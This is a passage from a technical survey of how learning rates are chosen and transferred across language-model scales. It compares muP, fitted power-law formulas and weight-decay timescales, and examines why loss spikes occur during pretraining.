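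The models had widths of 128 to 2,048 and trained for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens. The standard parametrization was close to muP in robustness and asymptotic loss, but its predictability error was about three times as large because training became unstable near the best learning rate. Restoring the embedding rate to $\eta$ removed the instability and brought all three measures level with muP's. Lowering the embedding rate in muP brought the instability back.

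The embedding layer's learning rate mattered most early in training. Lowering it partway through a muP run left the final loss about 0.1 to 0.2 higher, with earlier switches increasing the loss more. Raising the rate early in a standard run stopped the instabilities. Kalra and Barkeshli call it counterintuitive that a layer that learns too slowly can make training unstable.

Everett and colleagues' results support this finding at a much larger scale. When they gave the standard parametrization separate rates, the hidden and output rates stayed in the same proportion, and only the embedding rate rose relative to them. That change alone lowered the loss of the 26.8-billion-parameter model from 2.625 to 2.576. The embedding rate may not need to stay fully constant, since Blake and colleagues got better results when it fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

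Of the other three differences, the initial size of the output weights had almost no effect. Raising the learning rate of the normalization layers made the standard parametrization less stable, while lowering it in muP did little. The effect of the attention multiplier is harder to judge because it depends on the other settings. Adding muP's multiplier to the standard parametrization made transfer less robust, but so did removing it from muP. Each configuration was run with only one random seed.

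### The AdamW timescale

The AdamW timescale that the K2-Horizon team tracked comes from treating a model's weights as a running average of past updates. If $u_t$ is Adam's update before multiplication by the learning rate, the AdamW step can be written as

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} + \eta\lambda\left(-\frac{u_t}{\lambda}\right)$$

This has the same form as the running averages inside Adam, and old updates fade over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. A run on $D$ tokens with batch size $B$ has $D/B$ steps, so the timescale, as a fraction of the run, is

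$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

If the learning rate is constant and $\tau = 0.1$, the final weights mostly reflect the last tenth of training. This description leaves out each update's dependence on earlier ones.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models under muP to find the best timescale. The models had 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters and trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. The best value depended on that ratio:

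$$\tau^* = 1.084\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{-0.527}$$

At 20 tokens per parameter this gives about 0.22, and at 200 about 0.07. Models trained on more data per parameter did best when they averaged over a smaller fraction of that data. Earlier work on image models, which go through the same data many times, had recommended a constant timescale.

For a given model and number of tokens, the best timescale stayed the same across a wide range of batch sizes, so the best $\lambda$ grew in proportion to the batch size. Bergsma and colleagues advise adjusting $\lambda$ rather than the learning rate. For a 610-million-parameter model, tuning $\lambda$ gave a lower loss than tuning the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes, though usually by less than 0.01.

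This may partly explain why the best learning rate falls with the token horizon. If $\lambda$ and the batch size stay fixed, a developer can reach the best timescale only by changing $\eta$, which then has to fall as $D^{-0.47}$. Bjorck and colleagues measured a slower fall, as $D^{-0.32}$. A rate tuned under muP on a short run might therefore still suit a long one if the developer adjusts the weight decay.

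### Whether the explanations conflict

Kosson and colleagues attribute transfer mainly to weight decay, and Kalra and Barkeshli attribute muP's advantage mainly to the embedding layer. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because each team kept constant what the other varied. Kosson and colleagues found a good embedding rate on the narrowest model and used it at every width, with or without muP. Kalra and Barkeshli used independent weight decay, scaling $\lambda$ so that $\eta\lambda$ stayed the same at every width. Their result concerns the embedding layer, especially early in training, while Kosson and colleagues' result concerns the hidden layers after the start of training.

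Kalra and Barkeshli disagree with Kosson and colleagues about whether transfer requires weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found that stable parametrizations transferred reliably without it, and that it couldn't fully stabilize the unstable ones. In runs with a fixed number of steps, weight decay made the loss more predictable but increased the asymptotic loss gap. The two groups may disagree partly because they differ on what counts as transfer. Kalra and Barkeshli's measures accept a best learning rate that changes at small widths and then approaches a limit. The best rates that Kosson and colleagues found without weight decay roughly fit that description, but a developer who swept only at width 128 would have chosen a rate four times too low for the larger models.

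Independent weight decay also stops being the right rule when wider models train for more steps. At 20 tokens per parameter, Kalra and Barkeshli found that transfer became less robust as they increased weight decay. A constant $D/N$ means a constant best timescale, so $\eta\lambda$ should be inversely proportional to the number of steps. The number of steps grows as $n^2$ if the batch size and depth stay fixed. The 2025 Complete(d) parametrization has the same consequence, according to the rules listed in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. When Kalra and Barkeshli tried it, the best rate shifted less with width, but the shape of the loss curve still changed.

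The timescale formula is harder to reconcile with the results of Kosson and colleagues, who trained every width on the same number of tokens. With tokens fixed, the best $\eta\lambda$ under the formula falls as $N^{-0.527}$, or roughly as $1/n$ when only width grows. muP with a fixed $\lambda$ also lowers $\eta\lambda$ as $1/n$, but that combination transferred badly in their sweeps. Between widths 512 and 2,048, their models went from about 310 tokens per parameter to 19, so the best product should have fallen by a factor of 4.3. Instead, the best product halved in the sweeps with muP and weight decay, and stayed the same without muP. The sweeps tested rates a factor of two apart, which is too coarse to rule out a steeper fall.

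### The case for muP

These findings are consistent with muP's most important rules. The best standard parametrization Everett and colleagues tested uses the same rules as muP for the hidden and embedding learning rates, and the one change Kalra and Barkeshli recommend is muP's embedding rule. The evidence for muP's treatment of the output weights is weaker, and the evidence contradicts muP's assumption of full alignment throughout training.

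Kosson and colleagues call muP with independent weight decay "perfectly valid and practical", even if it works for reasons that its inventors did not foresee. It provides the extra warmup without a new schedule to tune, and it handled high learning rates slightly better than the schedules they tried in its place.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a different explanation for transfer, which does not require full alignment. They split each update into a few dominant directions, which lower the loss most, and the remaining directions. In Llama-style models trained under muP, the dominant directions accounted for most of the fall in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models. If the dominant directions largely determine the best learning rate, tuning a narrow model is enough to find it. This explanation is still a conjecture,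 and the pattern was weaker with the Muon optimizer.

muP with independent weight decay has also worked outside language modelling. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a learning rate on a small image classifier of width 128 and used it for larger models on a different dataset. On three models of similar depth to the small one, muP did about as well as the paper's own method. It did not transfer well to a much deeper model, where the steps appeared to be too large, but muP's original theory covers only width.

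The main practical correction is to the advice in *Tensor Programs V* to use the same $\lambda$ at every width. In the sweeps by Kosson and colleagues, a developer who followed this advice and copied the best learning rate from width 128 would have trained the width-2,048 model at an eighth of its best rate.

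## How accurate each method is and what it costs

Finding a learning rate uses compute, and so does training with a wrong one. A fair comparison of the methods has to count both. As a share of one full run of the target model, the total is

$$\frac{\sum_i N_i D_i}{N D} + \frac{D_{\text{extra}}}{D}$$

The target model has $N$ parameters and trains on $D$ tokens, and the sum covers every run in the search. $D_{\text{extra}}$ is the number of additional tokens the target model needs, with the developer's chosen learning rate, to reach the loss that the best learning rate would have given after $D$ tokens.

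A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that loss may fall only as compute to the power of −0.05, in which case a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about 40% more or less compute. This conversion assumes that the model grows along with the data, because the same extra compute lowers loss less if it is used only to train on more tokens.

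### Fits from smaller models and from shorter runs

Yang and colleagues measured the second cost directly for fitted formulas. They trained GPT-2-style models with 22 million to 707 million parameters on 5 billion to 100 billion tokens. The models all had 12 layers and differed only in width, and the batch size and weight decay strength stayed the same.

The best learning rate followed a power law only over short ranges of model size and token count. Power laws fitted to the results for 20 billion to 40 billion tokens, or to the two smallest models, predicted learning rates that were too low for the larger runs.

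To see what such errors cost, they predicted the best rate for the largest model at 100 billion tokens in two ways. One used the same model on fewer tokens, and the other used smaller models on all 100 billion. They also compared the ordinary learning rate with the effective learning rate, the size of a step relative to the weights. The table shows the extra training that each prediction would have required:

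| Search budget, share of the target run | Shorter runs, ordinary rate | Shorter runs, effective rate | Smaller models, ordinary rate | Smaller models, effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% | – | – |
| 17% | 13.7% | 1.0% | – | – |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 55% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A budget of 21% of the compute for one full run of the target covers one run on 5 billion tokens and one on about 16 billion, or one run each of the models with 22 million and 124 million parameters. But finding the best rate takes more than one run at each size. Yang and colleagues tried about ten rates at every size, so their search used about ten times the compute shown in the table, or roughly two full runs of the target. Their introduction accordingly describes the budget as a share of a full sweep at the target's size. Trying only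 five rates would still take about as much compute as one full run.

With the ordinary rate, more search used more compute than it saved. Raising the search budget from 21% to 38% of a run saved extra training equal to about 7% of a run but used another 17%, even if each sweep counts as a single run. Switching to the effective rate saved about as much and needed no further runs.

The advantage of shorter runs over smaller models is less certain. Yang and colleagues found it consistently when they averaged over several target lengths. For this target, however, the ordinary rate did slightly better with smaller models at two of the three budgets where they tested both. The best results also differ very little. At the 21% budget, the 1.3% and 2.2% penalties come from losses only 0.0005 and 0.0011 above the lowest.

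### Why the line bends

The explanation that Yang and colleagues give rests on the length of the weights. Normalization layers cancel the length of most weight matrices, so what matters is how far each step turns them, which the effective rate measures. Under AdamW, the length drifts toward an equilibrium, as described earlier, and this takes about

$$\frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\ \text{steps}$$

With their weight decay strength of 0.1, that is 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.002 but about 330,000 steps at 0.000015, the lowest rate they tested. Their longest run was 200,000 steps.

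The effective rate is proportional to $\eta$ until the length of the weights settles, and to $\sqrt{\eta}$ after that. If a longer run needs half the effective rate, the learning rate has to fall to a quarter when the weights settle early, but only to a half when they never settle. A line fitted to runs that settle early therefore predicts half the correct learning rate for runs that never settle. The best learning rate falls as runs get longer, so long runs gradually move from the first case to the second, and the plot of best learning rate against run length bends upward.

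The test used AdamH, a version of Adam that keeps each matrix at a fixed length and so sets the effective rate directly. On a 64-million-parameter model, the best effective rates lay almost perfectly on a straight line when plotted against the number of tokens. At small search budgets, AdamH needed much less extra training than AdamW.

The method is harder to apply with AdamW, because users set the learning rate and not the effective rate. Yang and colleagues had swept the target itself, so they knew which effective rate each learning rate produced. A developer without such a sweep would have to calculate the effective rate from the weight decay, the initial weights and the length of the run, or measure it in a short run.

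The experiments were also much smaller than the training runs for which developers most need a prediction. The largest model had 707 million parameters, and the longest extrapolation from shorter runs was from 8 billion tokens to 100 billion, a factor of about 12. The experiments covered only one architecture, one dataset and one weight decay strength, so the percentages are best read as a ranking of methods at small scale, not as forecasts for a model with 100 billion parameters.

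### What else moves a fitted formula

A fitted formula also depends on choices unrelated to scale. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes an 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, fitted its own formula to models of about 5 billion and 10 billion total parameters. The result depended strongly on the form of the equation and on which text was used to measure the loss. For the target model, this formula gave a learning rate of 0.00051, while Poolside's gave 0.00016. The paper doubled Poolside's value as a rough adjustment for the different schedules, but the results still differed by a factor of 1.6.

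Fitting a formula can take a small share of a large run's compute if the formula is extrapolated far enough. By a rough estimate, the 24 sweep runs in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* used 10% to 22% as much compute as training Laguna XS.2. The figure depends on the sizes of the two middle models and excludes the decay phases. The share is low because XS.2 trained on many more tokens than the sweep runs, which also makes the extrapolation risky.

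By the same kind of estimate, the 28 runs behind the fit by Zhou and colleagues took about nine-tenths as much compute as one run of their 12-billion-parameter target, assuming active parameters were a similar share of the total at every size. Their muTransfer search used a 2-billion-parameter proxy trained on 200 billion tokens. Testing seven learning rates with this proxy would have taken almost half the compute of a target run, before any search over the seven initial weight scales they also considered. muTransfer therefore did not clearly take less compute than the fitted formula, and it gave the worse model.

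The gap also remained after Zhou and colleagues trained both 4-billion-parameter models on another 100 billion tokens of better data while lowering the rate. The model with the fitted rate scored 43.5% on MMLU, an English knowledge test, and 42.8% on its Chinese counterpart, against 42.2% and 40.6% for muTransfer. The researchers also searched for separate rates for the embedding, hidden, output and routing weights under the standard parametrization and gained almost nothing. They suggest that modern architectures already keep the layers in balance by normalizing queries and keys. When they left this normalization out of the calculation, the attention scores grew with width, as muP's theory predicts.

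### Testing muP at 10 billion parameters

The GPT-3 test in *Tensor Programs V* showed that transferred settings could train a good model, but nobody swept the 6.7-billion-parameter target to see whether a different rate would have been better. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, made that check at a larger size. The models had 12 layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, which gave 2 million to 10 billion parameters without the embeddings, and each trained on about 190 billion tokens at three base rates. The last column applies the three-point parabola formula from earlier to Lingle's losses:

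| Parameters | Loss at 0.0039 | Loss at 0.0156 | Loss at 0.0625 | Bottom of the parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2M | 3.791 | 3.766 | 3.814 | 0.013 |
| 40M | 3.016 | 2.983 | 3.004 | 0.018 |
| 600M | 2.513 | 2.459 | 2.466 | 0.027 |
| 10B | 2.238 | 2.167 | 2.169 | 0.030 |

The middle rate was the best of the three at every size, so testing them on the smallest model would have identified the best one for a model about 4,000 times as large. But neighbouring rates on the grid differed by a factor of four, and at 10 billion parameters the highest rate did almost as well as the middle one. The best base rate estimated from the parabolas was more than twice as high for the largest model as for the smallest. Lingle also found that the best rate drifted slightly on a finer grid.

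According to the parabola, using the middle rate raises the largest model's loss by about 0.008, or 0.4%. That is equivalent to losing roughly 8% of the compute, by the conversion that Qiu and colleagues use. The estimate is rough because the three points are so far apart. The penalty is about as large as for the straight-line fits with the ordinary rate, but the search took far less compute, since three runs of the smallest model use well under 1% of the compute for the largest.

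Lingle also changed one part of the set-up at a time in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The best rate still transferred with biases, a cosine schedule, two newer activation functions and keys shared among all heads. It also transferred with batches four times smaller or larger, after Lingle corrected the rate by the square root of the batch size. In four cases, it did not transfer from the smallest model:

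| Change | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Trainable multipliers in the normalization layers | Removing them restored transfer and improved the largest models |
| Attention scores divided by $\sqrt{d}$ | Transfer returned with 32-bit arithmetic and an average over three seeds |
| Lion, an optimizer whose updates have the same size for every weight | Transfer returned with an average over three seeds |
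| PyTorch's version of weight decay | Leaving it out of the proxy improved transfer |

The failure with $\sqrt{d}$ is odd because Lingle used heads of the same size at every width, so dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ instead of $d$ only multiplied the attention scores by a constant. In theory, that shouldn't affect transfer. The cause seems to have been low-precision arithmetic and noise in the narrowest model, which a developer with one tiny proxy and one seed could easily have mistaken for a fault in muP. The other failures match later findings. Blake and colleagues also had to remove the trainable multipliers, and Kosson and colleagues traced a much larger upward drift to the same version of weight decay.

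Without muP, a learning rate tuned on a small model can fail badly on a larger one. In Lingle's comparison sweep under the standard parametrization, the best rate tested fell from 0.016 at width 128 to 0.004 at width 512 and 0.001 at width 2,048, the largest width. At that width, a rate of 0.001 gave a loss of 2.74, while 0.016 gave 7.25, which means that the model had learned almost nothing.

A proxy also has to be trained on suitable data. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) tuned proxies under muP on artificial text with different statistical structure and found that the best learning rate changed with the text. Nobody yet has a rule for choosing the proxy's data, but in those experiments the median of the best rates from several kinds of text transferred well.

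### muP with other optimizers

Qiu and colleagues tested muP on Muon and two related optimizers, Shampoo and SOAP, which also work on whole weight matrices. muP's requirements stay the same, but the resulting rules differ. For Muon, the learning rate should be proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of outputs}}{\text{number of inputs}}}$$

so it doesn't change at all for a square hidden matrix. A developer who applied Adam's rule and divided the rate by width would make the updates of a wide model much too small.

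In training runs of 100 million tokens, as width rose from 128 to 4,096, the best learning rate changed less under muP than under the standard parametrization for every optimizer tested. Some best rates still drifted upward because muP's theory assumes infinitely wide layers and so misjudges the size of these optimizers' updates at real widths. Splitting each matrix into fixed-size blocks removed most of the drift, and so did rescaling each update by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

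They then trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, so wider models also trained for longer. muP's theory doesn't cover this case, but the best learning rate at width 256 was still close to optimal at width 2,048. The best independent weight decay fell in inverse proportion to width, in line with Kalra and Barkeshli's results for this setting.

With these two rules, all three optimizers reached AdamW's loss with about 1.4 times less compute, at sizes from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When Qiu and colleagues instead divided both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay by width, Muon's advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times. The wrong scaling rule therefore required at least a quarter more compute for the same loss, and would have made Muon look barely better than AdamW.

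They advise caution when the width changes by more than a factor of ten, because Everett and colleagues found in larger sweeps that muP can set the learning rate considerably too high for models trained on a fixed number of tokens per parameter. For width changes that large, they suggest fitting a power law to the remaining drift and applying it on top of muP.

### A simpler rule at 1.4 billion parameters

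Some developers have found muP unnecessary. Marin, an open project for developing language models, compared it with a much simpler rule, which divides the learning rate by the increase in model width (*621 MuP*). The team swept the learning rate on a 150-million-parameter model and found that 0.003 worked best. They divided that rate by four for a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which was four times as wide. They then trained a second model of that size with muP, using a base rate from a separate sweep.

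The two models ended with about the same loss, and the muP run had some loss spikes. Marin decided that muP was probably not worth the added complexity for now. This was one team's small test, with a fourfold change in width and no repeated runs, but the result is easy to reconcile with the other evidence. The simpler rule divides every layer's learning rate by the width ratio, which is what muP does for hidden weights. Its main error is in the embedding layer, where a rate four times too low may do little harm. At a width ratio of 64, as in Lingle's experiment, the embedding rate would be 64 times too low.

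### HyperP: combining a parametrization with a fit

Fitting and muP are similar enough to combine. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that a developer can build a fitted formula into the model's scaling rules, so that the base learning rate stays about the same at every size. The developer can therefore use theory for one kind of growth and a fitted formula for another.

HyperP, the method in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, uses a variant of Muon that fixes the norm of each update and rescales every hidden weight matrix to its original norm after each step. The learning rate therefore directly sets the size of a step relative to the weights, much like the effective rate. HyperP omits weight decay, which would have almost no effect because the rescaling undoes any shrinkage. This leaves the developer one fewer setting to tune.

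The fixed norms take care of width. Theory supplies a rule for depth, and a fit supplies one for the token horizon:

$$\eta = \eta_{\text{base}}\left(\frac{L}{L_{\text{base}}}\right)^{-1/2}\left(\frac{D}{D_{\text{base}}}\right)^{-0.32}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $D$ the number of tokens. The smallest model had 8 layers, 208 million parameters and 10.4 billion training tokens, and its best rate was 0.02. The largest dense model had 24 layers and 3.8 billion parameters. At the same 50 tokens per parameter, it trained on about 190 billion tokens, and its rate was

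$$0.02 \times 3^{-1/2} \times 18.3^{-0.32} \approx 0.0046$$

In sweeps at up to 20 layers, 0.02 remained the best base rate. In a separate test at a fixed 50 tokens per parameter, the best rate without the depth rule fell from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24. With the rule, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016.

At the largest size, ordinary Muon with an extended version of muP would have needed 1.58 times as much compute as HyperP to reach the same loss. When HyperP kept its fixed norms but not its transfer rules, the ratio fell to 0.70, meaning the muP baseline needed less compute. The transfer rules therefore improved compute efficiency by a factor of more than two. The comparison with muP is less informative because that baseline did not correct for the token horizon, which grew 18-fold. Some of HyperP's lead may come from this correction, which a developer could also add to muP.

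The token correction, fitted to a single small model, is also the part most likely to need refitting. *Truncate or Not?* (2026), a study of transformers that reuse the same layers several times, applied the same correction and found it too weak, because the best rate fell faster than the correction predicted as the token budget grew. In *Summer-22B*, Ryu and Han (2025) combined muP with fixed weight norms for a video model and found an exponent of about 0.5.

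Another combination uses muP unchanged. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) transfers the learning rate from narrower to wider mixture-of-experts models with muP, then uses short runs to fit a rule for adjusting the rate to the token horizon. This avoids a search over trillions of tokens, which would take too much compute even on a small proxy model.

### Comparing muP with the fitted exponents

muP scales the hidden learning rate as $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, while most fitted formulas use the number of parameters, $N$. If only the width grows, $1/n$ corresponds to $N^{-1/2}$, as in the comparison with K2-Horizon's rule above. If the depth grows in proportion to the width, then

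$$N \propto n^3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \eta \propto \frac{1}{n} \propto N^{-1/3}$$

For a model with eight times as many parameters, the rate falls to 35% of its original value if the exponent is −1/2 and to 50% if it is −1/3. A rule for depth can change the exponent. CompleteP leaves the hidden-layer rate independent of depth, so the exponent stays at −1/3. The older rule with $\alpha = 0.5$ also divides the rate by $\sqrt{L}$, which returns the exponent to −1/2.

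Fitted exponents need one more correction, because developers often give larger models more tokens. The right-hand column shows the exponent of $N$ if tokens grow in proportion to parameters:

| Rule | Exponent of $N$, tokens fixed | Exponent of $N$, tokens proportional to $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| muP, width only | −0.50 | No rule for tokens |
| muP, width and depth | −0.33 | No rule for tokens |
| Zhou and colleagues | −0.22 | −0.57 |
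| Microsoft | −0.23 | −0.55 |
| Poolside | −0.46 | −0.73 |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) | −0.54 | −0.79 |
| K2-Horizon | – | −0.50 |

The exponents from K2-Horizon and *Dobb* include the effect of growing token budgets, so neither is directly comparable with muP's −0.50, even though K2-Horizon's appears to match it. Fits with a separate token term give exponents both above and below muP's. Zhou and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth constant, so −0.33 is the natural comparison for their −0.22.

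For a tenfold increase in parameters at a fixed token budget, an exponent of −0.23 lowers the learning rate to 59% of its original value, and an exponent of −0.54 lowers it to 29%. A developer who used the wrong exponent would get a learning rate that is off by a factor of two, or by a factor of four after a hundredfold increase in parameters.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* also helps to explain why studies disagree about whether the best learning rate rises or falls with more training tokens. At a given batch size, the best rate fell as the number of tokens increased. When the batch size could grow with the token budget, longer runs favoured higher rates, as in StepFun's Step Law. Finding both patterns in one project supports the view that the treatment of batch size is the main reason for the disagreement. The fitted formula was also tested on a 1.7-billion-parameter model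 that was not used to fit it.

### The three methods side by side

Developers have used both formulas and muP on models far too large for a learning-rate sweep. K2-Horizon's rule set the rate for a model with 375 billion parameters. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centred models with up to 70 billion parameters, whose settings were transferred from a small proxy model using muP. Successful runs of this size show that a rate was usable, but evidence that it was close to the best comes only from much smaller models. The table therefore lists the two kinds of evidence separately.

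| | Tuning each size or copying | Fitted formula | muTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search cost, in target runs | About 6 for a full sweep of six rates, none for a copied value | About 0.1 to 2 in the examples above | Under 0.01 in Lingle's test, 0.07 in the GPT-3 test |
| Engineering cost | Low | Moderate: many comparable runs and careful fitting | High at first: new initialization, separate rates and checks |
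| What must stay fixed | For a copied value, nearly everything, including batch size and token horizon | Architecture, data, schedule and the treatment of batch size and weight decay | Data, token horizon and most of the design apart from width, with suitable weight decay |
| Largest model with alternatives tested | 8B, with two rates | 12B, against muTransfer only | 10B, with three rates |
| Largest use | 175B, OPT with a changed GPT-3 rate | 375B, K2-Horizon | 70B, Jais 2 |
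| Typical failure | A rate from a shorter run is too high for a longer one | The trend changes beyond the data, but the prediction still looks plausible | The best rate drifts, or a coding mistake goes unnoticed |

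## Whether the learning rate causes loss spikes and whether they can be prevented

A team that rewinds after a loss spike often resumes at the same learning rate. If that rate was too high, rewinding doesn't remove the cause, and more spikes will probably follow. But if the spike came from an unusual batch, from Adam's running averages or from a faulty processor, a well-chosen rate might not have prevented it. There is evidence for both views, and they are compatible because the learning rate sets the size of the steps, while other conditions determine how large a step is safe at a given moment.

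### When a step is too large

The simplest case is plain gradient descent on one weight. Suppose the loss is $kx^2/2$, where $x$ is the distance from the best value and $k$ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the sides of the valley rise. One step changes the distance to

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta k)\,x_t$$

The loss grows when the learning rate times the curvature, $\eta k$, exceeds 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it. With a curvature of 25, each step lands 1.5 times as far away on the other side.

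In a real network the curvature changes from place to place, so a run can cross this limit and later return below it. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* demonstrates this with two weights and the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$. The valley is steep far from the point where both weights equal 1. If a run starts on a steep part with a learning rate of 0.95, its loss rises tenfold within two steps. The run then settles in a flatter part, where the curvature is 2.01 and the limit is 2.11. The learning rate causes this spike, but the spike ends without a change to the rate.

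Curvature can also rise gradually during training until the step size is too large for it, according to earlier research that Wortsman and colleagues summarize. A constant learning rate that was safe for the first half of a run may therefore become unsafe later. With Adam, the limit applies to the curvature after adjusting for the optimizer's rescaling, and is about $38/\eta$ when $\beta_1$ is 0.9. Whether rising curvature causes the spikes in large runs is still an open question.

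### Evidence for the learning rate

In 2023, Wortsman and colleagues showed that small models develop the same instabilities as large ones when the learning rate is raised. One occurs in the attention layers, where the scores that compare queries with keys become so large that each token attends to only one other token. Every model whose largest score exceeded 10,000 diverged. They predicted from the trend in smaller models that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would exceed 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01, and the model diverged when they trained it.

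The second instability affects the logits, which drifted to very negative values in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. These experiments show that a high learning rate is enough to cause both instabilities. They are weaker evidence about the spikes in today's large runs, because those runs use learning rates hundreds of times lower and because the experiments concern slow divergence rather than sudden spikes.

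*K2-Horizon* provides evidence from full-size runs. The 0.9B model's learning rate fell along a cosine curve, while the other models kept their peak rate throughout pre-training. The table shows when spikes began, including those on discarded branches, and how often they occurred on the path to the final model:

| Model | Peak rate | Schedule after warmup | Spikes in the first 40% of the run | Spikes kept per 100,000 steps |
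|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.0008 | Cosine | 91% | 11 |
| 3.7B | 0.0004 | Constant | 46% | 20 |
| 7B | 0.0003 | Constant | 43% | 37 |
| 32B | 0.00015 | Constant | 52% | 9 |
| 36B-A4B | 0.0004 | Constant | 67% | 3 |
| 375B, first phase | 0.00014 | Constant | 49% | 40 |
| 375B, second phase | 0.00014 | Constant | 62% | 30 |

If spikes were spread evenly over a run, 40% of them would fall in the first 40%. In the runs with a constant learning rate, the share was not far above that. The 0.9B model, however, had only about six spikes in the last 60% of its run, when its learning rate averaged about a third of the peak. The team's previous model, which also used a cosine schedule, had most of its spikes early too.

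The K2-Horizon team suggests that the constant learning rate caused the late spikes. This is plausible, but no two of these runs differ only in their schedule. The 0.9B model, for example, was also the smallest, used a different vocabulary and trained on far fewer tokens.

The last column shows that the peak rate alone doesn't determine how often a model spikes. The 375B model had the lowest rate, yet over its two phases it had about 34 spikes per 100,000 steps, more than any other model except the 7B. The 3.7B and 36B-A4B models are a closer comparison because they had the same width, learning rate, weight decay and batches at every step. The 3.7B model had 225 spikes, while the 36B-A4B model had 30. The 36B-A4B model has more layers, a mixture-of-experts design and a different form of attention, so something in its architecture probably made spikes less frequent at the same rate.

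The later training of the 375B model allows a comparison within one model. This stage lasted 57,000 steps, and the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak during the first 32,500. The loss spiked 12 times, or about 21 times per 100,000 steps, compared with 30 in the phase before, and ten of the 12 spikes barely met the definition. Training was rolled back three times, about as often as before, but the rollbacks were shallower. The lower learning rate may have made spikes milder more than it made them rarer, but the data and the sequence length changed at the same time.

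### The same batch from a different checkpoint

Google's PaLM team tested whether unusual data caused the model's loss spikes. After a spike, they rewound training and skipped the batches around it. When they trained on the skipped batches from a different checkpoint, the loss did not spike. The data alone was therefore not enough to cause the spike, which must also have depended on the weights or the optimizer state.

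This result also makes it less clear why skipping batches works. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested skipping on small models trained at deliberately high learning rates (*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, 2026). When they skipped the batch that set off a spike and restored the earlier optimizer state, another spike soon followed. Hiding the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well. In these runs, individual tokens set off the spikes, but the model was already vulnerable to them.

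### How Adam's averages can lag behind

Adam divides its average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. With the common settings, the average squared gradient changes more slowly. If a weight's gradients suddenly become much larger, the average gradient therefore adjusts first, and the weight moves too far.

Suppose the gradient jumps to a new constant value, so much larger than before that the old gradients no longer matter. After $k$ steps, the weight moves per step by the learning rate times

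$$\frac{1-\beta_1^k}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^k}}$$

The table gives this factor for $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and two values of $\beta_2$:

| Steps after the jump | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, weights can move by several times the learning rate per step for dozens of steps when the gradients are unusual. With 0.95, the lag has almost no effect. Several studies cited by Wortsman and colleagues found that lowering $\beta_2$ removed loss spikes. Lowering it requires no extra compute but makes the estimate noisier, which is why Porian and colleagues needed a higher $\beta_2$ for small batches. All the K2-Horizon models used 0.95 and still had spikes, so this lag is unlikely to be the main cause there.

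### Molybog's theory of a chain reaction

Another explanation involves $\epsilon$, the tiny constant in Adam's denominator. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, studied four models at Meta. Those with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters had no spikes, the one with 65 billion had some, and the one with 546 billion had many. Yet the largest model used about a fifth of the learning rate of the two stable ones. The proposed sequence is:

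1. An early layer has learned useful features, and its gradients become much smaller than $\epsilon$.
2. Because $\epsilon$ now dominates the denominator, the layer's weights almost stop moving.
3. With nearly fixed weights and very large batches, the layer's gradients look almost the same at every step.
4. The later layers keep changing, until a batch arrives that requires different features from the early layer. Its gradients rise above $\epsilon$.
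5. All the layer's weights start moving again at once, in directions that are poorly matched to the shape of the loss. This raises the gradients further, and the loss jumps.
6. The gradients begin to vary from step to step, which ends the chain reaction. Usually the loss then comes back down.

The fifth stage can be abrupt. For example, with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and a steady gradient of $10^{-10}$, a weight moves by only 1% of the learning rate per step. If the gradient jumps to $10^{-7}$, the next update is about 31% of the learning rate.

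Measurements support parts of this account. In the largest model, gradients in the early layers grew one step before the loss did. Molybog and colleagues also found the predicted pattern of updates in some layers of the larger models but not in the two stable models. The theory explains why skipping a batch, which removes the trigger, can help, but it doesn't explain why some spikes don't fade.

It also suggests that slightly lowering the learning rate would not fix the problem. By a rough calculation, the rate that avoids divergence in this state is inversely proportional to the number of parameters, which would make it far too low for ordinary training. Reducing $\epsilon$ addresses the problem more directly. When Wortsman and colleagues lowered it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ in a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, the loss improved and the gradients no longer collapsed.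 Raising it to $10^{-6}$ made training unstable.

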